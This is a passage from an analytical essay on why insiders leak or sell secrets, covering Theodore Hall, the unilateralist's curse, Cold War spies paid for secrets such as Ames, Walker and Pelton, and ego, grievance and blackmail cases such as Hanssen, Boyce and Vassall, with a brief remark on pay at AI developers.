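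Even if the higher estimate is right, the leak shortened a monopoly that would have ended anyway. The argument works only if the danger fell within those two to five years.

Hall himself gave up the premise that the Soviet Union was a fit recipient. In a statement quoted in The Independent's *Obituary*, he said he had been mistaken about "the nature of the Soviet state", though he still thought that the "brash youth" he had been "had the right end of the stick". A defender can argue that deterrence requires only that rulers want to survive, not that they be good. That may be true, but it is not the reason Hall gave Kurnakov. It also ignores the possibility that the recipient will pass the design on to others, which the leaker cannot control.

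*The right to decide alone.* Hall told his wife, Joan, that he would rather make a big mistake, even one that ruined his life, than fail to act out of timidity. He also felt that putting off the decision amounted to making it. He was right that doing nothing has consequences too, but this mistake could have ruined many other lives, and he could not have taken the secret back. He later said he had not been acting against the intentions of the American people, who did not know at the time that the bomb existed. Secrecy had shut the public out, so one could argue that an insider had to decide. But many other insiders were in the same position, so this argument doesn't give Hall the right to decide alone.

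### The unilateralist's curse

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) explain in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* why the number of insiders matters. Suppose several people could each leak a secret, and all of them want only what is best for everyone. Each estimates whether the leak would do more good than harm, and the estimates differ because everyone makes errors. If people act on their own estimates, the secret gets out as soon as one person favors leaking it, even if the average estimate is against it. The person most in favor is also the most likely to have overrated the leak.

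Suppose a leak would be harmful, and each person has a probability p of wrongly judging it to be right. If N people judge independently, the chance that all of them hold back is (1 − p)ᴺ, so the chance that at least one of them leaks is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. If each person's chance of error stays at 1%, the chance of a leak rises from about 10% with ten people to about 63% with 100 and over 99% with 500.

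The 63% figure assumes that people judge independently. Colleagues in a laboratory talk to each other and read the same newspapers, so they tend to be right or wrong together, which lowers the chance that somebody leaks. If they always agreed, the chance would be 1%. The example also assumes that the leak is harmful, so it cannot show that Hall was wrong, but it does show that someone in his position needs stronger evidence than someone who is the only person able to act.

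Bostrom and colleagues calculate how much stronger the case for acting should be when several people can act. In their simple example, the true value of acting is as likely to be good as bad, and each person's estimate of it is subject to an error of similar size. If only one person can act, he should do so whenever his estimate is above zero. If four people can act, each should do so only if his estimate is at least one standard deviation above zero. This is because each person's choice matters only if everyone else has held back, which is evidence that he is too optimistic.

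Their remedy is a "principle of conformity", under which anyone in this situation should become less willing to act alone, by enough to cancel out the bias. He can talk to the others, lower his own estimate, or follow a rule such as a majority vote. If a real vote is impossible, he can guess how one would probably go. Hall could not have polled his colleagues about spying, but he could have guessed their views. He would have had some support, though there is no sign of a majority. In December 1944 the KGB's New York station reported, at third hand, that Greenglass knew people at Los Alamos who thought it necessary to keep the Soviet ally informed.

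The paper discusses the best-known counterexample, Daniel Ellsberg's leak of the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Most of the people with access to the history would presumably have voted against the leak. The paper responds that we may remember the times when acting alone turned out well and forget the failures, and that the vote could include outsiders whom the decision affects. A wider vote might have supported Ellsberg but probably not Hall, because it is hard to imagine most Americans agreeing in 1944 to give Stalin the design of a secret weapon.

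### Scientists with similar fears who did not spy

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, joined the British team at Los Alamos because he feared a German bomb. In a passage quoted in *Joseph Rotblat*, he says he resigned as soon as he learned, in late 1944, that the Germans had abandoned their project. Lindorff writes that he left because the Soviets were excluded, but Rotblat's own account is the better evidence. He was the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds. American officials suspected him of spying and forbade him to tell his colleagues why he was going, according to Pugwash History's *Rotblat* (2009). His resignation therefore could not start a debate, and it did nothing to prevent a monopoly.

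The paper on the unilateralist's curse also cites Rotblat as a possible example of the curse. In 1939 he realised that a uranium bomb might be possible and at first decided to tell nobody. When war broke out he changed his mind and confided in colleagues, which, according to the paper, started the British bomb project.

Niels Bohr, the Danish physicist, agreed with Hall that the Soviets should hear about the bomb, but he wanted the Western governments to tell them. In 1944 he met Churchill and Roosevelt and urged them to approach Stalin before the bomb was ready, while the allies could still agree on international control. Churchill was hostile, and that September the two leaders decided to keep the secret and have Bohr watched. In November 1945 Soviet intelligence sent a physicist to question him in Copenhagen. The Wilson Center's *CWIHP Bulletin 4* includes the KGB's report on the visit.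 By most accounts Bohr told him little that the Americans had not already published.

In June 1945, seven scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory, led by James Franck, wrote a report to the government. They argued that the United States could not keep the bomb to itself for more than a few years, and that a surprise attack on Japan would start an arms race and ruin the chance of international control. They proposed demonstrating the bomb in an uninhabited place first. In July, one of the seven, Leo Szilard, collected about 70 signatures on a petition asking President Truman not to use the bomb before Japan had seen detailed surrender terms and refused them. The petition did not reach Truman before the bombing of Hiroshima.

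The failure of all these efforts cannot be why Hall turned to spying, even if a defender might say it proves the official routes were useless. He went to the Soviets in October 1944, eight months before the Franck Report. Bohr had tried by then, but in secret. Hall is not known to have tried any of the official routes himself.

### What set Hall apart

Bohr had a Nobel Prize and could get an appointment with the president, while Hall was a teenager whom few people in Washington would have listened to. Resigning would also have been harder for Hall than for Rotblat. Hall told Kurnakov that the army was about to draft him and that he expected to stay at the laboratory in uniform. These circumstances help explain why he did not copy Bohr or Rotblat, but many other junior scientists also lacked influence, and they kept the secret.

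Hall's politics made a bigger difference. Bohr and the Chicago scientists wanted an agreement between governments, in which the Soviets would accept controls in return for information. Hall gave the Soviets information and asked for nothing in return, which makes sense only if he already trusted them.

Hall also had help from his friend Saville Sax. According to the KGB cable, handing over the report was Sax's idea and he advised Hall to do it, but Hall later described the decision as his own. Either way, Sax gave him someone to discuss it with, a messenger and a link to the Soviets, since Sax's mother worked for Russian War Relief, an aid organisation with communist ties. A scientist with the same fears but no such friend would have had to find a Soviet agent by himself.

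Youth and overconfidence probably lowered his inhibitions. Hall described his younger self as "immature, inexperienced and far too sure of myself", and remembered thinking he ran very little risk. But after one meeting with him in New Mexico, Lona Cohen walked into a security search at the railway station with his notes hidden in a box of tissues. She got through by handing the box to a guard while she looked for her ticket.

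Age and cleverness cannot fully explain what Hall did, though, because Roy Glauber was also young and clever. Glauber was a few weeks older than Hall, had roomed with him at Harvard and went to Los Alamos at the same time. He knew in 1944 that Hall had met a Soviet agent, but he neither joined Hall in spying nor reported him.

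## Money and the Cold War moles

Theodore Hall asked the Soviet Union for nothing, but many later spies began by naming a price. *Decade of the Spy*, a chapter of an official history of American counterintelligence, says the United States arrested or stopped more than 60 Americans who spied or tried to spy in the 1980s. It attributes most of this spying to money rather than ideology.

Money is a motive if the insider would have kept the secret had nobody paid for it. He may have debts or bills he cannot meet, or he may simply want to be richer. He may also want the payment as proof that somebody values him more than his employer does. We would expect a needy seller to stop once he has paid his debts, and a greedy one to carry on as long as the buyer pays. Someone who wants proof of his worth might refuse a sum that would clear his debts if he found it insulting.

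### Aldrich Ames

In September 1983 the CIA put Aldrich Ames in charge of counterintelligence for its Soviet operations, which gave him access to every case involving a Soviet intelligence officer. He also had permission to meet Soviet embassy officials in Washington, because the CIA hoped to recruit them.

A month later he separated from his first wife. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *An Assessment of the Aldrich H. Ames Espionage Case* (1994), he agreed to pay her $12,600 in instalments and to take on $33,350 of credit card and other debts. On 16 April 1985 he left an envelope at the Soviet embassy requesting $50,000, slightly more than the two amounts combined. In return he named two or three Soviets who had offered to work for the CIA. Ames believed that the KGB controlled these men and that the information was therefore worthless to it. He received the cash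 on 17 May and, he said later, "figured I was finished".

On 13 June he handed over documents that identified more than ten CIA and FBI sources. By his account, the KGB had not asked for them or promised him more money. The Soviets executed several of the people he exposed.

Ames would probably not have gone to the embassy in April without his debts. The sum he asked for is consistent with this, and he told the committee's chairman that money worries first made him think of espionage. But he also said that his situation was "not a truly desperate" one, and the debts cannot explain what he did in June, after the KGB had paid him. He said he went further because he felt he had crossed a line and could not go back, knew the KGB would give him as much money as he could ever use, and wanted to get rid of the Soviet sources best placed to tell the CIA about him. So he acted mainly out of need in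 April, and out of greed and self-protection in June. The change may have been less sudden than he made it sound, because he told the FBI that he had worded his first letter so that the Soviets would expect more.

Ames was also a heavy drinker. Police arrested him for intoxication in 1962, and after a car accident in Mexico City in the early 1980s he was too drunk to answer police questions. He had been drinking for more than 20 years before he sold anything. Drinking may have weakened his inhibitions, but it gave him no reason to sell secrets. He would have had the debts even if he had been sober, and the plan he made in April was careful.

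Whether Ames acted out of contempt for the CIA is harder to assess. The committee's report shows disappointment rather than contempt in the years before the sale. In 1972 his superiors in Turkey judged him unsuited to field work, and he seriously considered resigning. Ten years later, neither of his supervisors in Mexico supported him for a more senior post. Yet the CIA promoted him that year, and his appraisals just before he began spying were good. Wilder (2017), in *The Psychology of Espionage*, quotes a 1994 interview in which Ames denied that he had given the Soviets secrets because he "thought espionage is a dirty game", a reason he dismissed as trivial. He was in prison by then and was talking about espionage in general, so his denial does not settle whether he despised the CIA, but it does not support contempt as a motive.

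### John Walker's ring

John Walker was a US Navy communications specialist who had lost money on investments. In 1967 or 1968 (official accounts differ) he went to the Soviet embassy in Washington and offered to spy. He sold key cards, which gave the settings for the Navy's cipher machines, along with details of the machines. A KGB defector said Walker's material had let the Soviets decipher more than a million messages.

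In 1974, about two years before he retired, Walker recruited Jerry Whitworth, a friend who held similar Navy posts. According to *Whitworth Spy Trial to Open*, a pretrial news report, the most sensitive material Whitworth allegedly supplied was the daily-changing codes for encrypting and reading classified messages. Whitworth received $332,000 through Walker between 1975 and 1984, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Navy Radioman's Sentence for Espionage Is Upheld*.

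Whitworth clearly would not have spied without the money. He had decided to leave the Navy in 1974, but he re-enlisted after Walker's offer, and his supervisors gave him the highest ratings. He can hardly have acted out of sympathy for the Soviet Union, because he agreed without knowing who the real buyer was. Walker had told him that he would sell the material to criminals, and Whitworth argued at his trial that he thought it was going to American allies.

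Walker also brought in two relatives. His brother Arthur, who had serious money problems, took a job with a defence contractor and supplied two documents for $12,000. His son Michael, a young sailor, received $1,000 and passed on more than 1,500 documents. *Decade of the Spy* says that Michael wanted to please his father as well as to earn money, which seems likely given how little he was paid.

Walker's investment losses may explain why he began spying, but not why he continued for at least 16 years and built a ring. His former wife, who had known about the spying almost from the start, reported him to the FBI in 1985. Wilder quotes him saying in prison that "money solves everything." He blamed his arrest on the Soviets, because they had stopped paying him and he could no longer afford to buy her silence.

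### Ronald Pelton

Ronald Pelton had no documents to sell. He had worked for 14 years at the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, and resigned in July 1979 because he thought he could earn more elsewhere. At the time, he was making about $24,000 a year and living in poverty with his wife and four children. He filed for bankruptcy that year.

In January 1980 he went to the Soviet embassy and offered to sell what he knew, including details of a secret American project that collected intelligence on the Soviet Union. KGB officers later questioned him in Vienna for about eight hours a day over several days. *Decade of the Spy* reports that they paid him at least $35,000 over five years, including $15,000 on one trip in January 1983.

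Among these spies, Pelton is the clearest case of someone who sold secrets because he needed money. He had been in financial trouble for years, and the known payments averaged only about $7,000 a year. A job that paid much better might have removed his motive. But he had already left the agency and lost his clearance when he offered to sell what he knew, so the agency could no longer protect the secrets by controlling his access.

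### James Harper and William Bell

The buyers also wanted technology that private companies were developing for the military. James Harper, a freelance engineer in California, began working for Polish intelligence in 1975 after a business associate introduced him. The Poles gave him a list of what they wanted and a $10,000 advance.

Harper had no direct access to classified files, so he relied on people who did. His girlfriend Ruby Schuler, whom he married in 1980, was a secretary and bookkeeper at a company working on the Minuteman nuclear missile. She let him into her office on evenings and weekends to photograph papers from the safe. She was the insider, and Harper was the broker who took her employer's secrets to the buyer. *Decade of the Spy* says she helped him out of "love and greed".

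In June 1980 the Poles gave Harper $100,000 in $100 bills at a meeting in Warsaw. The FBI told a court that he had sold more than 100 defence secrets for a total of $250,000, according to USA Today's *Spy case loss is 'beyond calculation'* (1983). The Poles passed the Soviets the documents, some of which described how the United States hoped to protect Minuteman missiles from a first strike. Harper confessed to selling the secrets for the "money and the thrill of it". A judge sentenced him to life in prison in 1984 and blamed the crime on greed.

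William Bell, an engineer, had worked on radar at Hughes Aircraft since the 1950s. An expensive divorce and a second marriage had left him short of money. In 1977 he made friends with a neighbour, Marian Zacharski, who ran the American branch of a Polish machinery company and secretly worked for Polish intelligence. They played tennis, and Bell showed him a classified document he had worked on. When the owners of their apartment complex decided to sell the units, Bell could not afford the deposit on his own, and Zacharski gave him the cash.

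Bell went on to sell designs and reports on radar systems (including a document on "quiet" radar), air-to-air and air-defence missiles, and a submarine sonar. He received a total of $110,000, mostly in $100 bills and gold coins. The FBI arrested him in 1981, and he got eight years in prison after helping to trap Zacharski. Asked whether he sympathised with the Polish government, he said that Zacharski "had found a fool who needed money" (Taylor and Snow, *Cold War Spies*, 1997).

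Bell's explanation fits the order of events, though it makes him sound like a victim. There is no sign that he was looking for a buyer before he met Zacharski. His betrayal required both his debts and a friend who noticed them and had the money ready.

### How the payments worked

Ames, Walker and Pelton volunteered and were paid, whereas Ana Montes was recruited and took no salary. A volunteer who wanted money had to prove that he had real access to secrets. Ames enclosed a page from a CIA staff directory with his own name highlighted. Joseph Helmich, a US Army warrant officer in Paris, had been writing bad cheques, and his commanding officer gave him 24 hours to settle his debts or face a court-martial. In January 1963 Helmich took a classified teletype tape to the Soviet embassy. The next day a Soviet officer gave him enough money to pay off all his debts and buy a miniature camera.

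Buyers often paid little for what they got. An Army expert thought the value of Harper's documents to the Soviets was "beyond calculation", but Harper received only about a tenth as much as Ames. Taylor and Snow, who studied 139 Americans charged with spying, could identify only four who had received more than $1 million. Sellers were in a weak position to bargain because they could not safely compare offers, and any buyer they approached might be an FBI agent.

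Once the buyer trusted a spy, the payments became regular. Whitworth's rose from $2,000 a month to $4,000 and then $6,000. Tommaso Mortati, a former American paratrooper who spied for Hungary in Italy, received $500 a month plus a payment for each report based on its importance. Ames usually collected between $20,000 and $50,000 in cash at a meeting. He deposited it in American banks in amounts below $10,000, because banks had to report larger deposits, and later carried large sums to Switzerland. He let colleagues believe that his second wife's family in Colombia was rich.

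The KGB also promised Ames money that it did not hand over. In late 1985 it told him it would hold another $2 million for him, which he later said "sealed his cooperation". A 1989 KGB statement listed about $1.8 million already paid and $900,000 set aside in Moscow. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence estimated that he had received about $2.5 million by his arrest, while Taylor and Snow give a minimum of about $1.4 million.

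Holding money back suited the KGB because it spent nothing until Ames collected, the money left no trace in an American bank, and he had a reason to continue. The seller had to trust that the money would be there. Helmich's handlers told him that each time they paid him, they put the same amount into a Swiss account. In 1980, 16 years after his last meeting with them, he went to the Soviet embassy in Ottawa to ask about the money and left without it.

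Taylor and Snow write that intelligence officers learn to pay a source early and get a signed receipt. This creates something like a contract and gives the officer more control than he would have over a source who acts from belief or revenge. *Decade of the Spy* says that after the first payment Helmich "belonged to them" for as long as he was useful.

That probably overstates the importance of the receipt, as with the small sums the Soviets pressed on Alan Nunn May. Ames had put his real name in his first letter, so the KGB could have exposed him before it paid him anything. Harper's attempt to get out suggests that the crime itself trapped him. In 1981 he anonymously asked a lawyer to seek immunity for him in exchange for working as a double agent. He failed to get it, and the FBI then overheard him talking about selling another 150 pounds of documents, according to Time's *The FBI cracks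 a case of missile secrets*.

### Sellers after the Cold War

People still try to sell secrets in much the same way. In April 2020 Jonathan Toebbe, a nuclear engineer for the US Navy, mailed a foreign government a sample of restricted documents about the reactors of Virginia-class submarines and offered to sell it more. That government gave the package to the FBI, and an undercover agent replied to him.

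Toebbe wanted payment in Monero, a cryptocurrency designed to hide who pays whom. The FBI sent him $10,000, then $20,000 and then $70,000. He left memory cards, one of them inside a peanut butter sandwich, at agreed hiding places while his wife, Diana, a teacher, kept watch. The FBI arrested them in October 2021, and a judge sentenced him to more than 19 years in prison and her to more than 21.

Being paid in cryptocurrency meant the couple didn't have to explain large amounts of cash, but it didn't help them find out who the buyer was. Toebbe's motive is not entirely clear. At his sentencing he talked about stress, drinking and his fear that American democracy was collapsing. Those troubles may have been real, but they don't explain why he charged for the documents.

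Gregory Justice, an engineer at Boeing, sold satellite information in 2016 to an undercover FBI agent he thought was a Russian spy. He received $3,500, according to The World's *At the center of most spy scandals*. He told the agent he needed money for his wife's medical bills, and the FBI found that much of this was true. But he was also sending thousands of dollars a month to another woman, and he complained that he did the work of people two levels above him without getting promoted. Need was probably his main motive, though the complaint suggests he may also have seen the money as recognition. Robert Hanssen, the FBI agent who spied for Moscow, is a better-known example of someone with both motives.

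### Does high pay protect an employer?

Need is not the only financial motive, but an employer could largely remove it by paying well. Pelton's case offers some support for this, since he left his job over pay and was bankrupt when he went to the Soviets. AI developers can pay researchers far more than a government agency can, so they are better placed to remove this motive.

James Hall III, a US Army signals intelligence specialist unrelated to Theodore Hall, appears to have spied for money without being in financial need. He sold secrets to East Germany and the Soviet Union from 1982 and received about $100,000. In 1988 he told an undercover FBI agent that he "wasn't terribly short of money" but had decided he never wanted to worry about it again. He thought the agent was a KGB officer, so he had less reason to invent a sympathetic excuse than a defendant in court would have, though he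 may have been boasting.

Ames was not poor when he began spying, and his spending grew with his income. In Italy he and his wife ran up phone bills of $5,000 a month, and he later paid cash for a $540,000 house. A higher salary might have prevented his first sale of secrets in April 1985, but probably no government salary could have matched what the KGB offered him afterwards.

In the early 1980s the American military raised the meagre pay of its lower ranks, yet *Decade of the Spy* counts 12 espionage cases in 1984 and 11 in 1985. These cases are only a rough test of the raises, because some of the spies had started years earlier and many were not in the lower ranks. They show that decent pay does not stop all espionage, but measuring how much it lowers the risk would require comparing how often well-paid and badly paid insiders with similar access sell secrets.

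Salary may also be a poor measure of financial pressure, since an income that is comfortable for one household may be too small for two. Ames and Bell were both professionals whose finances had suffered from a divorce. Thomas Cavanagh, a Northrop engineer who tried to sell radar secrets in 1984, was living apart from his wife and deeply in debt.

Cavanagh's employer was about to have his security clearance reviewed, and he feared the review would expose his debts and keep him from getting a higher clearance. He tried to raise the money from people he thought were KGB officers but who worked for the FBI. Helmich's commanding officer also made his debts more urgent by giving him a day to pay them. *Decade of the Spy* suggests that Helmich might never have gone to the Soviets if the Army had helped him instead. That is plausible, but he spent his later payments on expensive cars and a house,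 so he could still have been greedy, with access to the Army's codes, after the Army paid his debts.

Fear of detection might have deterred Ames more than a raise would have. He later said he might not have started spying in April 1985 if he had known he would have to take a lie detector test the following year. He took the test in May 1986, and the CIA's examiner passed him.

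## Ego, grievance and compromise

Gregory Justice complained that Boeing had not promoted him, which could suggest wounded pride or a wish for revenge. People who write about spies often treat the two as one motive.

Insiders motivated by ego want to feel important or clever, and those motivated by grievance want to punish an employer. Both betray secrets willingly. A compromised insider would rather keep the secret, but feels he has no choice because someone is pressuring him through blackmail, threats or leverage over his relatives.

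A slight at work can strengthen both ego and grievance as motives for spying. To tell them apart, we can imagine the insider in another job with a fair boss. His grievance would be gone, but if he spied to feel clever, he would probably still want to spy.

After Aldrich Ames's arrest, the CIA surveyed 1,790 randomly chosen employees. Wilder reports that they rated thwarted ambition, anger, lack of recognition and loneliness as more dangerous than debt. These were opinions about other people, though, and Ames himself had gone to the Soviet embassy because of his debts.

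### Robert Hanssen

Robert Hanssen joined the FBI in 1976 and spied for Moscow in 1979–81, 1985–91 and 1999–2001, volunteering each time. He gave away thousands of pages of classified documents and the identities of dozens of human sources, at least three of whom were executed. The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General (2003) interviewed him at length for *A Review of the FBI's Performance* and concluded that greed, ideology and career resentment either did not apply to him or did not fully explain his spying.

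He first approached Soviet military intelligence in November 1979, eight months after joining a counterintelligence squad in New York. The investigators listed several reasons, including low self-esteem, a desire to prove himself cleverer than others, a lifelong fascination with spying, the money, and his belief that he could get away with it. According to Wilder, he had been reading the FBI's files on Russian agents, thought their methods amateurish, and was curious whether he could do better.

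Grievance explains little of Robert Hanssen's spying. The investigators thought the insecurities he brought to the FBI mattered more than anything that happened to him there. His career was progressing normally when he volunteered to the KGB in 1985. It went wrong later, and in 1994 the FBI removed him as head of a unit. But he did not resume spying for another five years, and by then he had other reasons.

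Money is harder to rule out as a motive for Robert Hanssen. Living in New York strained the family's finances so badly that his wife once broke into their children's piggy banks to get through to payday. Soviet military intelligence paid him at least $21,000. When his wife caught him with a Soviet message in 1981, he broke off contact and, by his own account, made several $1,000 donations to charity on a priest's advice. He chose the KGB in 1985 partly because he thought it paid better. It gave him at least $500,000 in cash and three diamonds, and he spent some of this on school fees, an extension to his house and a Mercedes for a stripper.

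By 1999 Hanssen was deep in debt, and his mother, who had given him more than $94,000, was running out of money. He set himself a target of about $100,000 and told the Russians he needed cash. He had also searched the FBI's computer system and discovered that the bureau suspected an innocent CIA officer of being the mole, who was in fact Hanssen himself. He said that the case gave him the excitement he craved, and that he wanted to save the suspect by warning the KGB.

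William Webster, a former FBI director who led a commission on the case, said in a PBS interview that Hanssen told the commission he had started spying for money and meant to stop. Hanssen's friend Paul Moore told CBS News that money got him started and pride kept him going. Hanssen's account deserves some suspicion, because a man who wanted to seem clever might rather give a businesslike reason than an embarrassing one.

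Without the debts he probably would not have gone back in 1999. In 1979 he may have needed both the money and the thrill. Money may also have been a motive in 1993, when he made a failed approach to the Russian successor of Soviet military intelligence. He said he was acting out of pity for an agency that did not know which of its agents were doubles, but he asked his mother for $10,000 the same day.

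Hanssen later offered a patriotic explanation as well. Wilder quotes him saying he had wanted to help bring down the Soviet Union and so "launched my own war". This was probably an excuse, since he had exposed Soviet officers who were secretly working for the United States.

### Pedro Leonardo Mascheroni

Pedro Leonardo Mascheroni, an Argentine-born physicist, worked at Los Alamos from 1979 until the laboratory laid him off in 1988. He wanted to build a giant laser that would produce energy by nuclear fusion. A Los Alamos panel thought his idea worth exploring and said it might cost as little as a twentieth as much as rival systems, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Zeal for dream drove scientist in secrets case*. James Woolsey, a former CIA director, helped him promote it, but the government chose a different type of laser. Mascheroni went on lobbying for two decades without pay,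 relying mostly on his wife's income, and once sent a senator a 319-page letter.

In 2007 he failed to get Congress to hold a hearing on the management of the nuclear weapons programme. The Federation of American Scientists' *Former Los Alamos Physicist Charged with Selling Nuke Info* reports that prosecutors described this as the turning point. Their indictment quoted him as saying that if he did not get his hearing, the American government "is going to be my enemy really".

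The next year he began meeting an undercover FBI agent who posed as a Venezuelan official. He said he could give Venezuela a nuclear bomb within ten years. The agent promised him nearly $800,000 and paid him $20,000. Mascheroni later admitted that he had passed on classified nuclear weapons data in November 2008 and July 2009, according to the Department of Justice's *Former Los Alamos National Laboratory Scientist Sentenced to Prison* (2015). He received five years in prison, and his wife, Marjorie, who had conspired with him, received a year and a day. Prosecutors did not allege that Venezuela had sought any secrets.

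Mascheroni would almost certainly not have made the offer if Congress had paid for the laser, but that does not show whether he wanted revenge or recognition. He kept promoting the laser, which revenge alone would not have required. In an FBI recording described in the Los Alamos Daily Post's *Watch Pedro Leonardo Mascheroni Of Los Alamos On Video Offering Nuclear Weapons*, he says his programme has two aims, nuclear weapons and commercial energy. Hugh DeWitt, a physicist who had attended his wedding, said Mascheroni had never been particularly interested in weapons and was probably overselling his skills to get the laser built. Ego therefore seems the stronger motive, with grievance making it easier for him to turn against the United States.

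Mascheroni told a reporter that he had wanted the money only as "political leverage", to create a case that Congress could not ignore. But in a recording quoted in New Hampshire Public Radio's *U.S. Nuclear Scientist Caught In FBI Sting Is Jailed For Espionage* (2015), he says, "I'm going to be the boss with money and power", and adds that he is no longer an American. The recording is better evidence, because he did not know the FBI was listening. Still, he had worked on the laser for 20 years for nothing, and he might well have helped a country that offered to build it and paid him little, whereas Hanssen needed the cash in 1999.

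### Spies who wanted to punish their employers

Jeffrey Carney, an American Air Force linguist in West Berlin, is a clearer example of grievance. He had lost his certification as a language instructor and blamed his supervisors' ill will. One night in 1983, after several drinks alone, he crossed into East Berlin to defect, but the East Germans persuaded him to return to his base and spy for them. He later said that each time he took out information he felt he was "slapping my supervisors in the face". Wilder also describes a bitter family visit just before he crossed and a strong desire to prove his worth, so resentment was not his only motive.

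William Kampiles joined the CIA in 1977 as a watch officer after failing to get into the branch that ran spies, and he soon clashed with his supervisor. He stole a top secret satellite manual partly to get the supervisor into trouble. After resigning under pressure, he sold it to the Soviets in Athens for $3,000. He then told a former colleague about his Soviet contacts, hoping the CIA would take him back as a double agent. He received a 40-year prison sentence. The grievance helps explain the theft, but his later behaviour looks more like ego, since he was trying to impress the CIA.

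### Christopher Boyce's anger at the government

Christopher Boyce was angry too, but mainly at the American government. In July 1974, aged 21, he took a $140-a-week job as a clerk at TRW, a Californian company that worked on CIA satellites. Within months he had access to the "black vault", a room used for secret messages between TRW and the CIA. From March 1975 to December 1976 he photographed or removed documents. His boyhood friend Andrew Daulton Lee sold them to the KGB in Mexico City and spent the money on his drug business.

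Boyce found it easy to get documents out. He said in 60 Minutes' *Interview with Christopher Boyce* (1982) that his colleagues sent him to buy alcohol with a satchel the guards did not search, and that they mixed daiquiris in the blender meant for destroying codes. Daniel Moynihan, vice chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, said on the same programme that the leak had made the satellites useless for a time because the Soviets could block them.

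In a statement to a Senate subcommittee, printed in *Senate Testimony* (1985), Boyce said that Vietnam, political assassinations, American conduct in Chile and Richard Nixon's resignation had left him with "a strong distaste for government" before he joined TRW. He already considered the CIA the enemy. He also said he had shown none of the usual warning signs, including disgruntlement.

He did mention one slight. In late 1974, only months before he began spying, a project manager had him temporarily transferred for refusing to make security badges for a visitor without the right paperwork. But he told the story to show how lax the company was, and he gave no sign that he had wanted revenge. Better treatment at work would not have addressed his grievances over Vietnam and Chile.

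Boyce's political disillusion was closer to a grievance against a state than to an ideological motive. Klaus Fuchs believed that the Soviet Union deserved the bomb, but Boyce expressed no such belief about the satellites. He told the senators that he had always tried to "tear down that which I could not accept". An employer cannot settle a grievance of this kind by treating its staff better.

But Boyce's explanations changed. At his trial in 1977, he said that Lee had blackmailed him. By this account, Boyce had seen evidence that the CIA was deceiving Australia and wrote a letter about it, which Lee's father was supposed to pass on discreetly for publication. Lee instead sold the letter to the Soviets and threatened to send a copy to TRW unless Boyce supplied more. According to the New York Times report preserved in the CIA's *Boyce/Lee Case* (1977), Boyce also admitted taking $15,000 from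 the Russians.

Five years later he told 60 Minutes that he had no objection to being called a traitor to the American government, and that if he could start again he would do the same thing, "only better". He repeated his claim about Australia. Moynihan called it a lie, but Gough Whitlam, the former Australian prime minister, told the programme that he and others at the top of his government had believed it. In 1982 he said he had taken the job because relatives told him not to condemn American intelligence unless he knew it from the inside, but in 1985 he said he had not known the work would involve the CIA.

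The blackmail story is the least convincing, because Boyce told it when he faced a possible life sentence. His political anger fits better with what he said afterwards, though by then he was serving 40 years and may have preferred to look like a rebel. Revulsion over Australia might explain a leak to the press, but it cannot by itself explain why he supplied satellite secrets to the KGB for 21 months. He probably also needed Lee, who found the buyer and carried the documents.

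### John Vassall and Clayton Lonetree

John Vassall was a clerk in the naval attaché's office at the British embassy in Moscow. In 1954 he went to a party where men plied him with drink and someone photographed him having sex with them. Soviet officers later showed him the pictures and threatened to expose him. The threat was real, because sex between men was a crime in both Britain and the Soviet Union. Vassall gave them secret naval documents, first in Moscow and then from the Admiralty in London, until his arrest in 1962. A judge sentenced him to 18 years in prison.

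Without the photographs, Vassall would probably never have spied. He could have ended the blackmail by confessing to the embassy, but he would have risked losing his job and possibly being prosecuted. The law against homosexuality therefore gave the Soviets much of their power over him. They also paid him, and he lived more comfortably than a clerk's salary allowed. The money does not explain why he began spying, but it may have made him less eager to find a way out.

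Jeffrey Carney had a similar secret. He was gay when this could have ended his military career, and he later deserted partly because he feared that an official examination would expose his sexuality and his spying. But the East Germans had not needed to blackmail him, because he had walked across the border himself. A secret like this makes an insider vulnerable, but it becomes a motive only when somebody uses it against him or he expects somebody to.

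Clayton Lonetree's case involved a gentler kind of pressure. He was a US Marine who guarded the American embassy in Moscow, and in 1985 he began a forbidden relationship with Violetta Seina, a Soviet woman who worked there. She introduced him to her "Uncle Sasha", a KGB officer, and Lonetree gave him information about the embassy and its staff. He kept in touch after a transfer to Vienna, where he also took money. In December 1986 he confessed to an American intelligence officer. In 1987 a court-martial sentenced him to 30 years in prison, and he served about nine.

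The KGB could threaten to report Lonetree for breaking the rules, but it could also let him hope to see Seina again. Wilder writes that emotionally dependent people will betray their own ethics to keep a relationship they rely on. If that was Lonetree's main motive, his case was less like Vassall's than the word "compromise" suggests, because he was trying to keep a relationship he wanted.

Pressure can also build without a secret affair. *Lessons Learned from Historical Counterintelligence Case Studies* (Camp, 2019) describes how Clyde Conrad, an American sergeant who sold NATO war plans to Hungary, drew in younger soldiers. He first asked Roderick Ramsay for small favours, such as photographing people and carrying money between countries, and only later asked him to steal classified documents. By then a recruit had done things he would not want to explain to the Army, though Conrad also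 chose soldiers who wanted money.

### How often do spies act under coercion?

Coercion seems rare among known American spies. In about 75% of Heuer's cases, the spy either volunteered or was recruited by a friend who had. At most about a quarter could have started under pressure from a foreign service, and many of those were presumably offered money instead. Heuer's discussion of motives covers money, power, anger, revenge, excitement and divided loyalties, but not blackmail.

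The true share of cases involving coercion could be higher than the case files suggest. Someone who gives in to blackmail has a strong reason to hide both the spying and the secret behind it. Attempts that the target refuses and reports do not appear in a count of arrests. If a blackmailed spy also takes money, as Vassall did, a researcher who must choose one motive may choose money because it is easier to document. Heuer's method of counting could also miss pressure from a friend, which Boyce claimed to have suffered.

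Some cases are also wrongly counted as coercion. The accused have a reason to claim it, since it presents them as victims, so an accurate count would have to reject some claims as well as add cases in which coercion was never disclosed.

### Pressure through relatives

Blackmail over homosexuality has lost much of its force in countries that no longer punish it. But an authoritarian state can coerce even an insider with nothing to hide by threatening the jobs, freedom to travel or safety of parents or siblings who live under its control.

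Hungarian intelligence used a milder version during the Cold War. In 1971 it recruited Zoltan Szabo, a Hungarian-born sergeant in the US Army who later brought in Conrad. Camp writes that Szabo's handlers promised him money and preferential treatment for his parents, who still lived in Hungary. Imre and Sandor Kercsik, Hungarian-born brothers who were doctors in Sweden, carried documents for the ring in their medical bags. They were also promised better treatment for their family.

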